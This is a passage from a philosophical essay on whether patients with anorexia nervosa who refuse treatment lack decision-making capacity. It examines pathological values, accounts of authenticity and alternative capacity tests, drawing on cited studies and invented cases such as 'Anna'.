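He compares this with drapetomania, a mental illness that some psychiatrists in the American South claimed to find in enslaved people in the 1800s. Its main symptom was a strong desire to escape. People who risked their lives to escape valued freedom above a safer life in captivity, and this value correlated with the supposed disease because doctors defined the disease partly by it. The correlation was real, but it didn't show whether the desire was the person's own.

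The objection is a good reason not to treat co-occurrence as proof, but other evidence could still help show whether anorexia produces the value. Suppose that patients' ranking of thinness over life reliably weakened after a few weeks of feeding, before anyone had tried to change their minds. Starvation would then be a plausible cause of at least some of the value's strength, because a nurse can measure a patient's weight without asking what she cares about. Parents might also help by describing what their daughter was like before she began losing weight. But it can be hard to tell when the illness began. Elwyn was restricting food at eight and was first diagnosed with anorexia at 18, with a body mass index of 11 and early organ failure. In such a case, doctors would have to compare an adult's values with those of a child of seven, who hasn't yet settled on the relevant values.

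The judgement about competence could be circular in a similar way. A psychiatrist might reason that Anna puts thinness above her life, that this is anorexia, that the value is therefore pathological, and that she therefore lacks capacity. The only thing he has learned about her is that she puts thinness above her life. If he reasoned this way about everyone, he would find incapacity in every severely ill patient who gave thinness as her reason for refusing treatment, and the rule against inferring incapacity from a diagnosis would no longer protect them.

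Assessors do use defining symptoms in other illnesses. Delusions are part of what makes a disorder psychotic, and a delusion about treatment can show that a patient lacks capacity. That inference isn't circular, because the assessor can check the patient's belief against a scan or a blood test. But he can compare Anna's ranking only with other people's rankings, which he has to ignore to stay value-neutral, or with what she wants at other times. The second comparison looks more promising, although she may have wanted the same thing for years.

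### Grief, faith and upbringing

Even if the third step is true and anorexia did produce Anna's value, it isn't obvious why that should count against the value. After his wife dies, a man may stop caring about the career he spent thirty years building. Most religious people got their faith from their parents, and some converts can trace theirs to a few weeks of crisis. None of these people chose what caused their values, and a doctor would be wrong to disregard their wishes for that reason. An origin outside a person's control can't be enough to discredit a value, because nearly all values have such origins.

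A defender of Tan's view could reply that the widower is responding to his wife's death and can probably explain why work now seems less important, whereas a disease can change a person's values without giving her any reason. This is convincing for a man whose priorities change because of a brain tumour, but less so for anorexia, at least as Elwyn describes it. Elwyn grew up with abuse and neglect, came to feel unworthy of medical care, and understands the illness partly as a way of meeting a need for safety when no help came. That account may not be complete, but it connects the illness to events in the person's life, much as grief is connected to a loss. Elwyn adds that clinicians' theories of eating disorders often "directly erased and invalidated the meaning of my experiences". Allowing assessors to attribute a patient's values to her disorder could make that more common.

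Doctors also respect some concerns that are connected to an illness. The philosopher Amanda Evans retells the case of Diane, an artist with bipolar disorder who stopped taking lithium because colours had lost their emotional intensity and her art was suffering. Some of that intensity may have come from the illness. Her psychiatrist still accepted her reason for stopping as a good one, and they agreed that a trusted friend would prompt her to get short-term medication when she next became hypomanic.

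Evans uses Diane's case in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values* to show why the same approach won't work for anorexia. Diane and her psychiatrist both wanted to reduce her symptoms but disagreed about how much she should give up to achieve that. Several psychiatrists and philosophers have similarly proposed incorporating anorexia patients' values into their treatment. Evans argues that doctors who try this will either return to paternalism or breach their professional ethics. Anna's doctors could let her choose the pace of refeeding or the time of day, but any plan that keeps her alive will make her gain weight, which is what she objects to.

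When a patient says that anorexia is part of her identity, Tan and her colleagues see a reason to doubt her competence, but Evans sees a reason to be more reluctant to intervene. Evans draws on the philosopher Daniel Groll's discussion of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. According to Groll, overriding him is especially troubling because the disagreement concerns something central to how he understands himself. Evans thinks much the same is true of many patients with anorexia.

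The comparison with the Witness works best for a patient who is wholeheartedly committed to being thin, and many aren't. Harcarik and colleagues observe that a patient may value thinness very highly while also wanting to live and to avoid the physical effects of starvation. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women about compulsion, and note earlier research suggesting that patients can change their minds about it in retrospect. If Anna would later be glad that her doctors had fed her, that seems to be some evidence in favour of feeding her. But it is weaker than it looks, because treatment aims to change how patients feel about weight, so their later approval is partly a sign that it worked. Interviews also leave out patients who died or stayed away from services, who might have answered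 differently, and Elwyn, looking back, thinks that coercive treatment helped keep the illness going.

### Calling a value pathological without disapproving of it

In principle, Tan's definition classifies a value as pathological by its cause, whatever its content. A hunger striker could weigh the same as Anna and refuse the same feeding tube, but his value would not be pathological because no disorder had produced it. Harcarik and colleagues object that finding a patient incapable because of the content of her values violates value neutrality. That is a fair criticism of an assessor who finds the love of thinness absurd, but it doesn't quite apply to a definition based on causes.

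A test that looks only at a value's cause still depends on a judgement about its content, because someone has to decide what counts as a disorder. Evans points out that the label "pathological" comes from psychiatry, whose authority over these patients is in dispute. The doctors who diagnosed drapetomania could also have said that they were looking only at causes, but they had already judged the value when they classed the desire for freedom as a disease. Evans has particular reason to worry about this in anorexia, because most patients are young women or belong to gender and sexual minorities, and doctors already override such patients too readily.

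Another approach is to define the abnormality by how a person's concerns are organized. Charland later hypothesized with Hope, Tan and Stewart that anorexia is a passion, in an old psychological sense of the word. *Anorexia Nervosa as a Passion* defines a passion as a long-term emotional syndrome "centred on a fixed idea, that directs and organizes a person's life" towards a goal. This may describe Anna better than a list of symptoms does. But it would also describe a mountaineer or the founder of a religious order, and Evans cites writers who compare anorexia to a kind of religion. To separate Anna from the mountaineer, an assessor would have to add that her goal is harmful or not worth the sacrifice, and would then be disapproving of its content.

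Probably no definition of pathological values can avoid disapproval and still pick out the patients Tan has in mind. For many purposes this doesn't matter. Almost everyone agrees that it is bad for a woman of 24 to starve, and doctors can offer treatment, argue for it and research better kinds on that basis. A finding that she lacks capacity is different because it removes her final say, and the law protects unwise choices precisely for cases where almost everyone else disagrees. Physicians still use the idea. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (Takimoto, 2022), a survey of physicians in Japan, Britain and the United States, found that those who thought patients lacked capacity put more emphasis on psychopathological values.

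### The authors' later position

Tan and her colleagues replied to the commentaries in 2006 and to a further critique in *A Broader Concept of Competence* (2009). *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (Hope, Tan and colleagues, 2013), written with the philosopher John McMillan, relies much less on the origin of a single value than their earlier work did. It draws on detailed interviews with females aged 15 to 26 and describes four ways in which anorexia can compromise autonomy, particularly over eating and weight.

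Patients can have problems with agency, meaning they struggle to do what they have decided to do. Anxiety can dominate a patient's beliefs, so that the real grounds for her decision differ from the reasons she gives. Her feelings can also conflict with the evidence, which makes her preferences and beliefs unstable. This instability raises doubts about which of her wishes are authentic, a question the same researchers studied in 2011 in interviews about the real self. They conclude that some of these problems, though not necessarily all, reduce competence to decide about treatment.

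This version is easier to defend. An assessor can look for most of these problems without deciding whether thinness is worth wanting. The diagnosis doesn't guarantee that a patient has them, so the assessor could reach different conclusions about two patients with equally severe anorexia. This version also accounts for both groups of findings from 2006, since anxiety that distorts a patient's thinking might also make thinness seem so important.

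It has less to offer when a patient's values are settled. If Anna asks for a feeding tube on Monday and refuses it on Thursday, or admits that she is too frightened to think about eating, her psychiatrist can explain what is wrong with her refusal without judging the worth of thinness. But if she has calmly given the same answer for years and acts on it without difficulty, he can point only to the origin of her value.

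## Whether a desire is the patient's own

Patients with anorexia often say that part of what they want isn't really theirs. If Anna said this about her refusal, her psychiatrist could rely on Anna's view of herself instead of a theory about where her values came from. Philosophers call a desire authentic when it is truly the person's own. They disagree about what makes it so, and some doubt that a doctor could ever tell.

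### What 29 women said about the real self

For *Anorexia nervosa and the language of authenticity* (2011), Hope, Tan and their colleagues interviewed 29 women being treated for anorexia at clinics across the south of England. They asked how the women understood their condition, what they thought of compulsory treatment and how anorexia affected their decisions. They didn't ask about authenticity or identity. But almost all the women talked about a real self, and for almost all of them its relationship to the anorexia was a significant issue, according to *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011), the Hastings Center's press release about the paper.

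Many of the women saw anorexia as separate from their real selves. One, aged 36, described a constant battle between her anorexia and "the real me, the logic part of me". Some spoke of a power struggle, and others said people around them could help the real self grow stronger.

Some patients separated themselves from the illness less clearly. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* (Ahlin Marceta, 2018) reprints several passages from the interviews. One patient hears a little voice telling her that she does want treatment and a much bigger one telling her that she is fat. Another says anorexia has made her meaner. A third calls it a huge part of her life and asks, "if that goes what am I left with?" She might agree that the illness came from outside her and still believe that it is now part of who she is.

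The researchers thought it was a hopeful sign when a patient separated herself from the illness, because this might help her overcome it, but they said nobody had yet tested whether such patients recover more often. In their view, an inauthentic desire isn't the same as a lack of capacity, and it can't by itself justify overriding a refusal of treatment. But a patient who refuses may be in serious conflict without expressing it at the time, so they thought doctors should follow her views over a period rather than simply give way. If the conflict persists, the researchers think it suggests that she lacks capacity, and that doctors might then be justified in overriding her refusal in her best interests.

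The claim that lasting conflict between desires shows incapacity needs more support. Bergamin, Luigjes and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, borrow the example of a woman who must choose between her daughter's dance recital and an important meeting at work. She can't reconcile the two, but both commitments are hers. A patient who wants to live and also wants to stay thin could be torn in the same way. Her case would be different if she disowned one of the desires and wished she didn't have it, and an interviewer would have to ask her whether she does.

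Treatment may also have taught some of the women to talk about anorexia as something separate. Many therapists encourage patients to think of the illness as distinct from themselves, a technique called externalisation. Participants in *Experiences of externalisation in recovery from Anorexia Nervosa* recalled feeling no such separation at first. They felt misunderstood when other people used this language, and they trusted the treatment less. In *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me*, a young woman called Rosie said her illness "was all of me", and remembered taking her diagnosis as proof that she was doing it right.

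When a patient says that her anorexia isn't the real her, she may have discovered something about herself, or she may have learned a way of talking that helps her recover. A therapist can reasonably encourage the idea in either case, but a psychiatrist would be justified in overruling her because of it only if it is true.

*Anorexia, Authenticity, and the Expert Perspective* (2011), a short reply in the same issue, addresses whether doctors may override a choice because it is inauthentic, which is the ethical question the study raises. It also refers to "so-called anorexia nervosa", which suggests some doubt about the label. The interviews show that patients find the idea of a real self meaningful, but they can't establish why doctors should side with one part of a divided patient against the other.

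### Four accounts of authenticity

Two more invented patients are useful to compare with Anna. The first is a woman of 22 who has had anorexia since she was seven and refuses a feeding tube for the same reason as Anna. She resembles one of the 14 young women interviewed for *Externalizing your eating disorder*, who was 22 and had had symptoms for 12 years. The second is a mentally healthy man of 40 who had a religious experience two months ago, became a Jehovah's Witness, and now refuses a blood transfusion after a car crash.

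On the simplest account, everyone has a true self, and a desire is authentic if it comes from that self. Ahlin Marceta (2020), in *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems*, discusses Tess, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. She had survived childhood abuse and was severely depressed. On Prozac her work and relationships improved, and she still did well after she stopped taking it at nine months. About eight months later her condition began to worsen, and she told Kramer, "I'm not myself". The drug may have restored the self she had before the abuse, but this explanation assumes that some part of a person stays fixed from childhood, which is hard to establish. Tess might also have confused who she was with who she wanted to be.

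Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin looked instead at a person's attitude to her own desires. A drug addict may want heroin and also want not to want it. In Frankfurt's terms, she has a first-order desire for the drug and a second-order desire to act on a different desire. Her craving is inauthentic because she rejects it. This account doesn't require a person to have created her own character, and it can count a desire for anything as authentic.

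White (2017), in *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, describes two standard objections. It isn't clear why a second-order desire should have authority over a first-order one, or why it doesn't need the backing of a third-order desire, and so on without end. The first objection matters in practice for anorexia. A patient might be ashamed of being hungry and wish she never wanted food, and on a simple version of the theory, her hunger would then be the inauthentic desire.

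White prefers to ask whether a desire fits the lasting values, beliefs and desires that make up the self. The regress ends there, because it makes no sense to ask whether the self is authentic to itself. John Christman similarly holds that a desire must fit a person's practical identity, meaning her characteristic way of thinking and reacting, developed over time.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp object that people often make good choices that are out of character, and that choosing a sandwich needn't express any deep value. White answers that assessors should consider authenticity only when the stakes are high, and should use it to interpret the ordinary tests of capacity. Suppose one patient believes that he will burn in hell if he accepts blood. Another knows that half of the patients who have a certain operation die, but is sure that he will survive because he is a fighter. An assessor might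 find both beliefs unreasonable. White would protect the first because it belongs to a faith around which the patient has built his life. The second is a mistake about the odds, and it could frustrate the patient's own wish to live.

On the fourth account, whether a desire is authentic depends on how it arose. According to Jon Elster, a desire is inauthentic if it was shaped by "a blind psychic causality operating 'behind the back' of the person". Ahlin (2017), in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires*, quotes a manuscript in which Tan and her colleagues similarly say that a person's authentic views are those she would have, or did have, without the disorder. Their idea of a pathological value has the same basis. But a desire with a bad history doesn't always seem inauthentic. In an example from the philosopher James Stacey Taylor, a mother beats her son when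 he doesn't practise the piano. He grows up to love playing, though he still condemns the beatings. It would be odd to tell him that his love of the piano isn't his own.

The four accounts give different verdicts on the three refusals:

| Account | Anna | The woman ill since she was seven | The convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true self | Not her own, if the real Anna is the part that doesn't want to die | No clear verdict, because nobody has known her as an adult without the illness | His own if the conversion revealed who he is, which his family may dispute |
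| Endorsement | Her own if she approves of caring so much about her weight; not if she wishes she didn't | The same question decides it | His own, since he embraces his new faith |
| Coherence with lasting values | Probably her own after ten years, though it conflicts with her wish to live | Her own, more clearly than Anna's | Not yet his own |
| History | Not her own, if anorexia produced it | Not her own, though nobody can say what she would have wanted instead | His own if he thought his way to it; doubtful if it overwhelmed him |

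The coherence account, awkwardly, gives the most protection to the person who has been ill longest and the least to the healthy convert. White accepts part of this, saying that anorexic values can become part of a patient's self if she holds them for long enough. In Bruce Miller's version, an act is inauthentic only if it is unusual, important and has no apparent explanation. The convert fares better under this test because he can explain himself.

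The psychiatrist can at least ask Anna whether she endorses her dread of gaining weight, that is, whether she would keep it if she could choose. But her answer may depend on when he asks. Bergamin and colleagues imagine a patient who enters hospital fully committed to avoiding weight gain but no longer fully endorses that aim after treatment. They conclude that nobody should judge authenticity at a single moment. That is sensible when there is time to wait, but a doctor treating someone as thin as Anna may have to decide within days, before he can find out whether her view will change.

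*The Thin End of the Wedge?*, by Tarasenko-Struc, describes an invented patient called E, whose case makes it harder to justify forced feeding by appealing to authenticity. E is 34 and has idolised thin women, above all her mother, since adolescence. She gradually gave up tennis, travel and most of her relationships to be thin. When her doctor warns that she will die within a year without psychotherapy, she says she is willing to take the risk because she can't imagine her life without anorexia. She endorses the value she places on thinness, and it fits the life she has led. She was also drawn to thinness before the illness took hold, so even the historical account may not show that her desire is inauthentic. Tarasenko-Struc argues that a principle against overriding capable patients would forbid her doctors to force-feed her. He also notes that nobody seems to know how many real patients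 embrace anorexia as fully as E does.

### Ahlin Marceta's rule

The philosopher Jesper Ahlin Marceta, who earlier published as Ahlin, asks when an observer is justified in judging that someone else's desire is inauthentic. He tries to answer this without choosing a complete theory of authenticity. Ahlin (2018), in *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?*, presumes that people's desires are their own. An observer can set this presumption aside only with enough reason to believe that the person would disapprove of the desire if she knew its causes and thought about it critically. This is still a theory of endorsement, but the observer looks for signs of rejection, which are easier to find than signs of approval.

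He draws his conditions from cases. A ballet dancer who loves dancing more than anything refuses minor surgery that would save her career. Her refusal is completely out of character, but nobody knows what caused it, so her doctor isn't justified in calling it inauthentic. In a real case, a man of 40 suddenly developed a sexual interest in children, and doctors found a brain tumour. The interest disappeared when they removed the tumour and returned when the tumour came back. His desire had an alien cause and was also a break with his character.

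An alien cause isn't enough by itself either, because a tumour could give a man who already loved sugar a craving for sweets. Even both factors together may not be enough. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a shy woman of 90 who began joking and flirting with young men because of untreated syphilis. She enjoyed the change and didn't want to lose it. Ahlin Marceta thinks it would be wrong to call her new desires inauthentic, so he adds a limit. The final rule applies only to people whose medical condition may influence their decisions in ways that harm themselves or others. For them, an observer is justified in judging a desire inauthentic to the extent that:

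- it results from causes that are alien to how the person is otherwise made up, physically and mentally
- it departs from her practical identity

Both factors must be present, and both come in degrees. The earlier version was instead limited to people who wanted to live by prevailing social and moral standards but had desires that were seriously undesirable by those standards. The new limit suits medicine better because a doctor no longer has to ask whether a patient wants to live conventionally.

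Ahlin Marceta tests the rule on "Amy", a composite patient whose words come from the interviews of 2006 and 2011. Amy is 25 and has recovered, but two years earlier, with a body mass index of 17, she refused medication and physical treatment. He finds an alien cause because anorexia is a disorder. The evidence about her practical identity is mixed. She disliked what the illness did to her personality and wanted to be able to eat normal amounts, but she also called the anorexia part of her identity and said her weight mattered a great deal. He concludes that calling her refusal inauthentic is justified only "to some limited extent", and he would want to ask her more questions. He adds that even a firmer judgement wouldn't by itself justify forced treatment, which also has to be proportionate.

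The rule would probably give a similar result for Anna. She could die, and anorexia may well have caused her value, but after ten years the value has become part of how she lives. Her psychiatrist would have to find evidence that it still conflicts with her other values and desires, such as her wish to stay alive. The woman who fell ill at seven had hardly any identity before her illness that her refusal could depart from, so the rule gives her doctors very little support. It doesn't apply to the convert, because he has no relevant medical condition.

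The rule's weak point is the idea of an alien cause. If anorexia is alien simply because it is a disorder, every desire it produces has an alien cause, and the rule depends entirely on the evidence about identity. Gadsby's objection to Tan applies here too, and Ahlin Marceta himself says that Amy's values may have caused her anorexia instead of resulting from it.

Limiting the test to harmful desires also requires a judgement about what is good for people. The man with the tumour and the woman with syphilis both had new desires with a physical cause. Ahlin Marceta treats the two cases differently because the man's desires were dangerous while the woman's were enjoyable, which has little to do with whose desires they were. Ahlin Marceta accepts that his account of autonomy isn't neutral about values, but replies that no standard of competence is. That is a fair reply, but someone who wants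 to overrule Anna because her refusal is harmful could give that reason directly, without appealing to authenticity.

By 2020 he was claiming less for the rule. He lists six kinds of problem it doesn't solve, including desires produced by indoctrination and patients with schizophrenia who no longer seem to want anything. He adds the shifting goals of people with borderline personality disorder, a condition he had earlier used to show that the rule worked in real cases. He now thinks the rule can be used to judge their particular decisions but can't explain why instability itself might make someone inauthentic.

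### Whether a doctor could tell

Before he proposed the rule, Ahlin had argued that no method could reliably show whether another person's desire was authentic. He took the idea from the philosophers Sjöstrand and Juth, who wrote in 2014 that authenticity was "highly problematic" as a criterion for autonomous decisions in health care. They still favoured a version of endorsement, on which what matters is what a person thinks of her desire once she knows where it came from, but they doubted that anyone could test patients for it.

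Ahlin extends this doubt to the main theories that are neutral about what a person desires. If an endorsement theory depends on what Anna would approve of in an imaginary, ideal state of full self-knowledge, there is nothing to observe. If she could actually enter that state, a doctor would have to confirm that she had done so and that her approval was genuine, which Ahlin thinks would take brain imaging that doesn't exist and a much better psychology of approval. Theories based on a desire's history have a related problem, because it is hard to fully explain why anyone wants anything, and harder to check the explanation.

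He concludes that authenticity shouldn't be a condition of informed consent. But a doctor who has good reason to suspect that a patient isn't being herself may have a duty to check again that she is competent. That seems a reasonable response to a suspicion the doctor can't prove. Anna's psychiatrist, for example, might return the next day, ask about her life before she was 14, or find out whether she ever wishes she could eat without fear.

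This argument may set too high a standard, though. Doctors cannot observe understanding or appreciation directly, so they infer them from what a patient says and does. A judgement about authenticity could rest on the same sort of evidence. White points out that Grisso and Appelbaum already use a similar approach for religious refusals. They suggest checking whether the patient held the belief before the treatment decision arose, and whether she has acted on it in the past. An assessor can find this out by talking to the patient and her family. These checks would help with the convert and the ballet dancer, but much less with Anna, because both answers would be yes and her doctors would still want to know whether the belief was hers.

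Some critics are more worried about how doctors would use the idea. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, argue that a doctor can judge whether a choice is authentic only after the patient has made it, and is then likely to approve the choices he expected and find the others inauthentic. They add that severe illness can change anyone's priorities quickly, so a patient who abandons her old views may be responding sensibly to her illness. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* raises a related problem with advance agreements that let doctors override a patient's later refusal. It argues that defenders of these agreements often presume that authentic desires are also rational and good for the patient, and treat inauthentic ones as destructive urges.

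White believes that authenticity can protect patients from this kind of interference. If a doctor has to compare a refusal with the patient's own lasting values, he has less room to apply his own. This works well for the Jehovah's Witness who has kept his faith for thirty years. For other patients, it depends on how the doctor uses the test. Authenticity adds to a patient's protection when it is a reason to respect an odd decision, but it gives the doctor another way to overrule her when it is an extra condition she has to meet. A doctor treating anorexia is tempted to use it as an extra condition.

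### Desires that come from an illness and are still one's own

Some philosophers think the cause of a desire doesn't matter. Zürcher (2022), in *Free will and the desire for suicide in mental illness*, makes this argument about the wish to die. He begins with the case of a 53-year-old man with severe bipolar disorder who wanted a lethal drug for an assisted suicide. Switzerland's highest court held that he couldn't have it without a prescription. It accepted that a lasting mental illness could make life seem no longer worth living, but distinguished a wish to die that expresses a treatable disorder from one that rests on a considered and lasting decision by a competent person.

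Zürcher thinks this distinction is misleading if "expresses a disorder" means that the disorder caused the wish. He notes that compatibilists, including Frankfurt, believe people could be free even if earlier events and the laws of nature determined everything they want. A person is free when she acts on desires that she approves of and that express what she cares about most. She didn't choose to care about those things, any more than most parents choose to love their children. If she can be free when earlier causes determine all her desires, she can also be free when an illness merely strengthens one of them.

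Zürcher accepts that a mental illness can make a patient incompetent by the ordinary tests. His argument depends on compatibilism, and he doesn't try to answer every objection to Frankfurt. He mentions a rival view that an autonomous person must also be able to respond to reasons beyond her own concerns. Anna might fail that test if nothing anyone said about her life could matter to her compared with gaining weight. Zürcher rejects this view because he doesn't think a person's motives have to be rational by an outside standard.

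Zürcher's argument is about suicide, but most of it also applies to anorexia. If he is right, Anna's doctors can't dismiss her refusal just by showing that anorexia caused it. They would still have to ask whether the refusal expresses what she cares about most, which isn't obvious because she also wants to live. E is much closer to the kind of person he has in mind. She has organised her life around thinness and stands by it, and fully explaining how she came to do so wouldn't show that the commitment isn't her own.

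### When treatment changes the values

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send current to particular circuits in the brain. Researchers have tried it on people with severe depression that drugs, psychotherapy and electroconvulsive therapy haven't relieved. In one of the larger studies that Beeker and colleagues describe, the patients' current episode had lasted 10.8 years on average. Six of seven patients improved substantially in one study, and three of 15 did in another.

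Some ethicists worry that a person whose mood depends on a stimulation device no longer governs himself. Beeker and colleagues think stimulation is more likely to increase a depressed patient's autonomy than to reduce it. Even a patient who can make competent choices may lack the energy and interest to act on them. If stimulation restores these, the patient can do more of what he already wanted.

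The harder case is a patient who starts to want new things. A man who has been depressed for 11 years might, once stimulation starts, want to travel and marry again. On the endorsement account, these desires are his if he is glad to have them. On the coherence account, they look doubtful because they don't fit the previous 11 years. A strict historical account would reject them, because an electrode acts outside a person's awareness at least as much as an illness does. Ahlin Marceta's rule would not apply to him, since his new wishes harm nobody. It could apply if the treatment made him manic and he gave away his house. Mania is a side effect in about 4 per cent of patients who have stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a different target in the brain.

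A defender of the historical account could say that treatment is the right kind of cause. The bioethicist Leon Kass, whom Ahlin Marceta quotes, contrasts drugs with practice and training. A person who faces her fears can see how her own effort makes her braver, whereas a drug changes her without her taking part. This contrast might support treating desires that come from psychotherapy as the patient's own. It wouldn't support the same conclusion about desires that come from electrodes or from the mental effects of tube feeding on a starving patient.

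Suppose Anna agreed to have electrodes implanted, stopped caring about her weight and was glad of the change. A doctor who had dismissed her old value because it had a physical cause would have to explain why he accepted the new one, which also has a physical cause. He could say that the new value is better for her, but that is a judgement about her welfare. He could say that she chose the operation, but she made that choice while she still held the old value. Or he could say that the new value fits what she cared about before she was 14, but he couldn't say the same of the woman who fell ill at seven.

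## Testing the ability to value, control or welfare instead

A doctor wouldn't have to say which of Anna's values are really hers if he could point to something she is unable to do. The four abilities test shows no such inability, so several writers have proposed testing for other inabilities. Some would check whether a patient can use her values at all. Others would check whether her emotions let her respond to evidence, or whether she can carry out her decisions. Hawkins would check whether she can look after her own interests.

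### The ability to value

Harcarik and colleagues start from the premise that we should respect people's decisions because people can deliberate about their goals and act on the result. Deliberating requires caring about something as well as knowing the facts. In their example, a person deciding whether to have a flu vaccination may know the side effects, the risk of infection and how long the trip to the clinic will take, and still have no reason to choose either way unless she cares about something. If she cares more about her household's health than about an hour of her time, she can make the decision and go.

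They divide this ability into four components. The first two columns below follow their account, and the third applies it to Anna.

| Component | How it can fail | What failure might look like in Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Having values | A severely depressed patient doesn't care whether he lives or dies, and refuses treatment only because he sees no reason to do anything | Nothing matters to her any more, including her weight |
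| Reaching them | A patient who had wanted treatment fears needles so much that the fear shuts out everything else he cares about | When anyone mentions the tube, she can't recall why she wanted to live |
| Reasoning with them | Over two days, a patient with schizophrenia agrees to a pacemaker when a reassuring senior cardiologist talks to him and refuses when a younger doctor comes to take him to surgery | She thinks treatment would be better overall and still says no, or keeps reversing her decision |
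| Acting on the result | A person with an addiction decides not to use drugs and then gives in to an impulse | She decides to accept the tube but can't let the nurse insert it |

They also distinguish values from desires. Someone can want something she thinks is unimportant, but if she values it, she thinks it would matter even if she didn't want it. When Anna says that gaining weight is worse than dying, she could be expressing a value or a fear. Her psychiatrist might ask her whether a friend would be right to risk death to avoid gaining weight. If the idea horrified Anna, that would be some sign that fear was keeping her from what she values.

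An impairment shows incapacity only if it meets two further conditions. It must be substantial, because everyone sometimes acts against their better judgement, and most people with addictions who do so still count as able to decide. Harcarik and colleagues leave the threshold to the assessor's experience. The impairment must also come from a dysfunction of the mind or brain that clinical science can explain, although the patient doesn't need a diagnosis.

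They describe the second condition as mainly an epistemic safeguard against mistakes. An assessor who finds a value bizarre may conclude that the patient is bad at valuing. The condition protects the man who won't leave his plants to go into hospital from that mistake, as long as nobody can identify a dysfunction. It protects Anna much less, because her anorexia gives the assessor a ready explanation for any impairment he thinks he has found.

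### Anorexia and the healthy limb

Harcarik and colleagues reject any general verdict on patients with anorexia. They use the interviews by Hope, Tan and their colleagues, in which many patients described two conflicting mindsets. One said that part of her wanted help while another part was "screaming at you to run 600 miles in the opposite direction". If a patient can't resolve such a conflict, Harcarik and colleagues count this as a failure of practical reasoning. Another patient longed for the melon her mother brought to the hospital and had decided to eat it, but she couldn't carry out the decision. Her hands shook and she wanted to throw the melon across the room.

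They compare these patients with a man who feels that one of his healthy limbs isn't part of him and wants a surgeon to remove it. He has a recognised condition, body integrity identity disorder, but he weighs a future of constant distress against one without the limb, prefers the second and acts on that preference. They find nothing wrong with his ability to value, even if his choice looks strange to a clinician.

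By the same reasoning, Anna seems able to value too. She dreads weight gain, wants to live, decides which matters more and refuses the tube. Harcarik and colleagues mention that amputation sometimes relieves these patients and improves their lives. This makes the man's choice easier to accept, but it concerns his welfare and is irrelevant to whether he can value. If we set it aside, a calm and consistent Anna should get the same verdict as he does. Harcarik and colleagues' proposal is more useful for patients who are torn or can't act on their decisions, and the interviews suggest there are many such patients.

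Scott Kim, one of the three authors, had earlier proposed a test with a different emphasis. Under that test, a patient lacks capacity if her decision comes from a pathology and she is inconsistent about things that matter greatly to her. Hass (2022), in *The values and rules of capacity assessments*, argues that inconsistency is a poor sign of incapacity. A man with a severe alcohol problem might refuse rehabilitation for years, nearly die, and then accept it. His acceptance would conflict with everything he had said, but it could be his clearest decision in years. On the other hand, a man with lifelong depression who refuses treatment for a curable cancer may be entirely consistent, because despair affects everything he thinks.

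The 2024 version handles the drinker better, since he can reach his values, explain his change of mind and act on it. Like the earlier version, it has difficulty with the depressed man if he can explain why he would rather die. Hass also points out that a long conversation may lead a patient to see that her refusal conflicts with what she cares about, but her doctor should have that conversation with or without a new test.

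Harcarik and colleagues accept that an assessor can't observe a patient's motives directly, and that the patient may be wrong about them too. A patient who has lost a value can look just like one who can't access it. They therefore want assessors to explore the ability to value when a patient seems to pass the ordinary tests but some dysfunction still appears to be influencing her decision, rather than tick it off on a checklist. They haven't written questions for the MacCAT-T or any other instrument, so two psychiatrists who accepted their theory might ask Anna different questions and reach different conclusions.

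### Emotions that fix a belief or a goal

Writers who want assessors to consider emotion often cite patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. According to Hermann and colleagues, these patients recover their full intellectual abilities but make disastrous everyday decisions because they can't use emotional cues. Their cases are good evidence that someone could do well on a test of reasoning and still decide badly. But these patients aren't much like Anna, who has very strong feelings about her decision.

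The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern is concerned with emotions that are too strong. Her patient Ms G refused dialysis after her husband told her he was leaving. Halpern calls this state a "concretized emotion-belief complex", in which the emotion gives the patient false beliefs about her future that no evidence can change while the emotion lasts. Hawkins adapts the case into one about Donna, an artist in her fifties with diabetes who has already adjusted well to losing one leg. Just after surgeons remove the other, her husband leaves her, and she refuses antibiotics and soon dies of an infection. Donna knows what an infection could do, but she can't give any weight to the life she would probably have once the shock passed.

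To apply this to Anna, her psychiatrist would look for an unshakeable belief about her future, such as that she would always feel disgusting at a healthy weight. He could introduce her to women who have recovered and see whether she becomes less certain.

If Anna admits that she might come to feel differently and still refuses, Halpern's account is little help. Hermann and colleagues report that Halpern wouldn't call a depressed patient incompetent for undervaluing his life, so long as he kept his cognitive abilities and could respond to evidence. Her account also works best for sudden shocks. Donna's doctors could have treated her for a few weeks and asked again, but Anna has felt this way for years.

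Charland's hypothesis that anorexia is a passion, a set of lasting emotions organised around a fixed idea, suits a long illness better. An assessor would need Anna's history, including what she has given up to be thin and whether anything still competes with that goal. But he would mostly learn how committed she is, and being committed doesn't make her unable to decide. To find that she lacks capacity without judging her goal, he would have to show that the passion prevents her from considering anything else.

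The evidence that emotional problems affect decisions in anorexia is incomplete. In *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, van Elburg, Danner and colleagues (2021) speculate that difficulty regulating emotion and tolerating uncertainty contributes to impaired capacity, and that strict eating habits may be a way of controlling uncertainty. In a two-year study they discuss, patients with diminished capacity still made poorer decisions after the researchers adjusted for weight, depression and difficulty identifying feelings. Those factors therefore can't fully explain the difference, and the study didn't measure how well patients regulated their emotions.

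Hermann and colleagues doubt that anyone could turn emotions and values into fixed criteria, because any rule would need a long list of exceptions. A sudden change of values may be a sign of illness or a reasonable response to learning that one is dying. A detached patient may be avoiding a terrible diagnosis, or may be autistic and deciding as she always does.

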